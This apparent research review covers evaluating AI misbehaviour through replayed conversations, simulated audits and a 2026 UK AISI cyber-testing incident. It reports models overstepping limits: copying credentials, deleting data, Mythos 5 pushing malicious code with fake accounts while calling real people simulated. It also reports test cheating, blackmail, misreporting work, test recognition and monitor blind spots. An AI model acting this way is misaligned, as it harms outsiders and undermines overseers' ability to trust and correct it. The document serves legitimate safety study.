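| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The traditional tests contained obvious clues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or requests to create a file called "solution.py". A replayed conversation has few such clues because a real person wrote the messages and the new model writes only one reply. The false alarms mostly came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

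Replaying users' conversations solves the realism problem for ordinary conversations, but probably not for severe scenarios. In the UK AI Security Institute's imitation of Claude Code, everyday tasks looked real, but chances to sabotage safety research looked like tests. A random sample of users' conversations would contain very few such chances.

### Why tools are the hardest part

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Recreating all of them can be impossible. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

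The team's solution was to have another language model make up the tool results. It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original conversation, including the tool results the older agent had received;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations;
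- read-only access to network services.

A judge, GPT-5.4, then saw the real and simulated endings of a task side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That figure may be somewhat too favorable, because the team spent eight rounds improving its instructions to the simulator and the judge. When OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, with the newer model as judge, the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

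The original conversation also helps less when the new model does something the old one never did, which is when a new failure is most likely. In one real case inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol lost access to some cloud files, searched hidden folders for login credentials, and copied them to another machine without permission. If the older agent had never looked in those folders, a simulator might have had to guess what was there, and the guess could determine whether the new model misbehaved.

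### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic uses to set its classifiers' threshold. People had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for such old data. About two-thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

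Old conversations can reveal new failures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in replayed WildChat conversations as in real use, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote those conversations.

WildChat worked much worse for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents, such as misreporting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll say that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. They also give an average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. It still makes sense that the errors were larger for these six, since WildChat contains little of the long, tool-based work that agents do.

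Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to test for serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

If ordinary failures predict serious ones, developers could learn something about catastrophes from cheap, realistic tests. But Petri's overall score may also mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about catastrophes. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Newer models may also simply do better on both tests.

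### What the method cannot see

OpenAI says the method, as used in the study, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit comes from the sample size, which was about 200,000 conversations from each of the older models. In a sample that size, a failure at this rate would appear once on average, and wouldn't appear at all 37% of the time. It would take about 600,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 20 million to measure its rate to within about 10%.

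A failure below this floor can still happen often. In July 2025, ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion messages a day (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT now answers 2.5 billion queries a day*). At that volume, a failure at the floor would happen 12,500 times a day.

The current number is probably higher. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes an OpenAI employee who said that search-like queries alone had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. If Google still handles the 14 to 16 billion searches a day that Kumar reports, ChatGPT would receive about 3 billion such queries a day, which would mean 15,000 failures a day at the floor. These totals cover all of ChatGPT, while the study covered only some of its models and users, so they indicate the scale of the problem, not the actual number of failures.

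Failure A from the earlier example, with a rate of 1 in 10 million, would happen about 250 times a day at the 2025 volume, but a replay of 200,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such failures, but note that it too would fail if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations never trigger.

Several other gaps have nothing to do with sample size:

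- **Missing users.** The main study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat.
- **Changing behaviour.** Users wrote their messages in response to the old model. They may ask a more capable model for different things, and an attacker will adapt to its refusals. The method tests only one reply, although early experiments with longer replays didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.
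- **Shared blind spots.** The same grading model counts failures before and after release. If it misses half of them both times, the forecast will look accurate and the real rate will be twice as high.
- **Hidden reasoning.** Graders need to read a model's reasoning to recognise some kinds of deception. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

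Finding new kinds of failure is harder still. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, which is encouraging, but that was the only new misbehaviour the team knew of in that period, and it was fairly common.

### Dividing the work between the two kinds of test

OpenAI proposes to keep its adversarial tests for failures that are severe but rare, and to use replayed conversations for the range of failures users are likely to encounter. Each new adversarial test takes manual work to design. Replay needs a large investment at the start, but after that its coverage grows mainly with the computing power used.

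In the earlier example, replaying 200,000 conversations could measure the rate of failure B to within about 7%, but failure A would need an adversarial test.

The blogger Zvi makes a similar distinction in *GPT-5.6*, caring little if a determined user can trick a model into hateful statements as long as it rarely makes them in practice. That rule is reasonable for insults, where each extra case does limited harm, but it would be a bad one for biological weapons, where a single success could be a catastrophe.

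Some severe failures, however, are common enough to appear in a replay. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions at severity level 3, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI then monitored real internal work and found an increase of similar size. In a later simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure must occur in at least 1 in 18,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of appearing in a simulation of that size.

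OpenAI still publishes results for the hard prompts and warns that they don't show error rates in ordinary use. It has been less consistent about checking its forecasts after release, the final step of its method. It couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, and it said it would make such checks a priority.

### What this implies for training data

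Williams and colleagues studied how to test models and didn't compare ways of training them, but their results suggest that failure rates on hard prompts are a poor guide to how much training each problem needs. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, forbidden sexual content was eight times as common as forbidden violence. A developer who divided training effort in proportion to the hard-prompt failure rates would give violence two and a half times as much effort as sexual content. That would make sense only if the violence failures were much more severe or much easier to fix.

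Hard prompts are a far better source of examples, though. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant hard prompts, but in only 0.039% of real replies. Collecting 100 such failures would take about 1,750 hard prompts or 256,000 replayed conversations.

A developer could therefore take most of the examples from hard prompts and use replayed conversations to estimate the real frequency of each type of failure. Those frequencies are needed to weight the examples in training.

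Training on failures from replayed conversations would also make those conversations less useful as a test, as happened with Anthropic's honeypots. The problem is easier to fix with replayed conversations because new ones arrive every day. A developer could train on failures from May and test the model on conversations from June.

The most realistic examples may not be the best ones for training. Anthropic's fictional stories improved Claude's behaviour although they looked nothing like real use. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on failures from replayed conversations and another on the same number of failures from hard prompts, then comparing the copies on later conversations and new attacks.

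## The UK AI Security Institute incident: when a model took real people for simulated ones

Replayed conversations rarely contain a chance to do serious harm, so testers have to invent most of the severe scenarios. They usually worry that the model will notice a scenario is invented and behave better or worse than it would in real use. Claude seemed to behave better in the blackmail scenario. In July 2026, however, a model attacked real people while wrongly stating that they were part of a simulation.

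### Measuring whether an audit looks real

Many invented tests run on Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. A language model called the auditor reads a scenario description, then simulates everything except the model being tested. It writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and makes up the results of the model's tool calls. If the model refuses or mentions a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try again. An unconvincing detail, such as a suspiciously convenient tool, can reveal that the scenario is a test.

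Testers can check whether an audit looks real by counting how often the model mentions being tested, but this misses suspicions it doesn't state. They can also ask a model to judge whether a single transcript is real, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labels real coding sessions as tests.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead used a "realism win rate", which builds on comparisons by Souly and colleagues. A judge model compares an audit transcript with a real one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it wrongly picks the audit. An audit picked over 5 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 20%, and a rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell the two kinds apart.

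The result depends on the choice of real transcripts. Ordinary coding sessions have low stakes, so a judge can do well just by guessing that the more harmful transcript is the test. Kissane and colleagues therefore also used a mixture that included real conversations involving harmful requests or users in unusual situations.

The order of the transcripts matters too, because judges tend to favour whichever comes second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, moving an audit from first place to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Opus 4.5, the increase was 7 to 9 points. Putting the audit first in half of the comparisons removes this bias, but the results still depend on whether judges see transcripts in pairs or one at a time. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. In pairs,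 the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. These figures come from only ten audits and ten real conversations, but they suggest that win rates are comparable only when the judge and the procedure are the same.

### Whether realism changes the behaviour

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and sends it back for revision if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios to include more concrete background and less obvious opportunities to misbehave. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone cut them by 37.2%, and the scenario changes alone by 21.7%.

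Most of the ten models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunity now came later, among routine material, and they overlooked it. A model can therefore score better on a more realistic honeypot without being any safer.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In their five debugging scenarios, the code had to pass an impossible test, and the user told the model not to change the test. The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error margins were wide.

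This is weak evidence that realism doesn't matter. The judge still picked correctly in about two-thirds of comparisons, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test.

Real materials also helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one such scenario, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate was near 0% with the real materials alone, 15.0% after the team rewrote the scenario, and 19.3% with both. Real conversations containing harmful requests also tended to lose to other real conversations.

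Souly and colleagues point out that if a task looks like a test wherever it occurs, a model will probably be just as likely to take it for a test in deployment, so its behaviour in the test can still be a fair guide. That applies only if the surroundings don't also reveal that it is a test.

In a newer method, the tested model criticises the auditor's drafts, the auditor revises each message, and the model chooses the more realistic version. This tripled the win rate for three of the four models tried and roughly halved their mentions of testing, but win rates stayed below 50%. Misbehaviour rose slightly in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell slightly in GPT-5.5.

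For the two Claude models, running more attempts and keeping the worst one found more misbehaviour than spending similar computing power on realism. A team looking for failures to train on may therefore do better with many less realistic attempts, though it has more reason to spend computing power on realism if it wants to trust a good score.

In these experiments, making tests more realistic changed measured behaviour only a little, and the direction of the change depended on the model. But more realistic tests don't remove all of a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often when Anthropic directly suppressed its recognition of tests.

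### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking ability that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training.

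In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It called the people it targeted "personas". A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

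Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this was one hard task with the filters off, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate in deployment.

In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. It could still have acted correctly by stopping and saying so, but UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. The error only partly explains the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

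Using the real internet made the test more realistic, but it also meant a failure could hurt someone. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Replaying the attack with better evidence

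At first the institute couldn't tell what Mythos 5 had understood. If the model had made an honest mistake, good evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this as follows:

1. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces its record with a summary of its work. The team produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
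2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas", then added up to 16 clarifications. Some were indirect evidence, such as the maintainer's account being older than the exercise. Others said outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with 25 runs at each of nine levels between 0 and 16 clarifications. A simulator without internet access made up the tool results.
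4. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications didn't reduce how often it attacked. With all 16, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs.

The team then added a section to the model's own notes telling it not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The direct instruction worked far better than the evidence, but not reliably. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be alarming when the model has been explicitly told not to attack real people. The model might have obeyed more often if the instruction had been in the system prompt or a user's message.

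When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they tested. It took the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer must be simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

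All of the clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is partly to be expected, because the maintainer was real and a model has less need of bad arguments when it reaches the right answer. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, which is better evidence. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in those 25 runs. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

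In the team's main comparison of seven models, six often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the team simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All seven models started from Mythos 5's notes, which described an attack already under way, so the replays are better evidence about continuing an attack than about starting one.

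### One hundred simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was, and ran eight models on each exercise several times. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and named a permitted target. The team measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
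|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly held back when an attack looked difficult and might attack if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

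These rates may differ from how often a model would attack in reality. It may attack more often if it thinks the internet is simulated, and less often if it thinks someone is testing whether it respects limits.

The first problem mainly affects GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The team left it out of the main replay results for this reason. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its attack rate on the real internet could be quite different from 32%, but the attacks broke the limits of the task whether or not the victims were real.

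The second problem is that newer Claude models may have attacked less because they recognised the tests. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models attacked far less and mentioned such tests much more. Recognition alone could explain the drop in attacks from 60% to 1% only if Opus 5 recognised at least 98% of the tests. That seems like a lot, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the drop comes from recognition rather than better alignment.

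### Anthropic's analyses

Anthropic had similar incidents in its own testing. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept saying that its targets were simulated. In September 2026, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

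Anthropic's experiments got results close to the institute's. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool results to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the task, and those copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. This is a useful control because the copies had the same abilities and saw the same evidence but had no attack to justify.

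Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's faulty reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this behaviour.

In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is far above the 1% and 0.3% in the institute's scenarios, which shows how much these rates depend on the scenario. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real use.

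Anthropic thinks changes to its training made biased reasoning less common in newer models. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a separate test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behave as they do because of better training or because they recognise tests. METR, an independent evaluator, may be able to help, since both organisations have arranged for it to review their incidents.

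Before these incidents, Anthropic had no test in which a hacking exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. Badly configured exercises are fairly ordinary, and both organisations had created one by accident.

### Whether to count misbehaviour in a setting the model calls simulated

The institute recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, mainly because it considers such descriptions unreliable. Mythos 5's reasoning described real people as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

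A rate that low can still matter. Suppose a system carries out 10 million tasks a day, and 1 in 10,000 offers a chance to do serious harm. If the model mistakes 0.76% of these 1,000 situations for simulations, and misbehaves in 60% of those it mistakes, it will misbehave four or five times a day. The error rate could easily be higher in severe situations, because they look more like tests.

Hacking exercises often involve attacking simulated targets, and a model that correctly recognises a simulation may harm nobody. All of the institute's replays were simulated, but Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of them, so recognising the simulation probably wasn't why it kept attacking.

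The recommendation makes sense for finding weaknesses. As with the blackmail test, though, the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often the weakness would cause harm in real use. Another useful question is whether the action would have been wrong inside the exercise. The agreed scope allowed attacks only on the permitted target, so attacking someone else was a violation even if that person was simulated.

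A developer who rewards a model for attacking less in simulated exercises might mostly teach it to recognise alignment tests. Training it to check whether a target is authorised would be useful in both simulations and real work, and would still leave it a permitted way to do the task. Some models already respond to information about authorisation. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.
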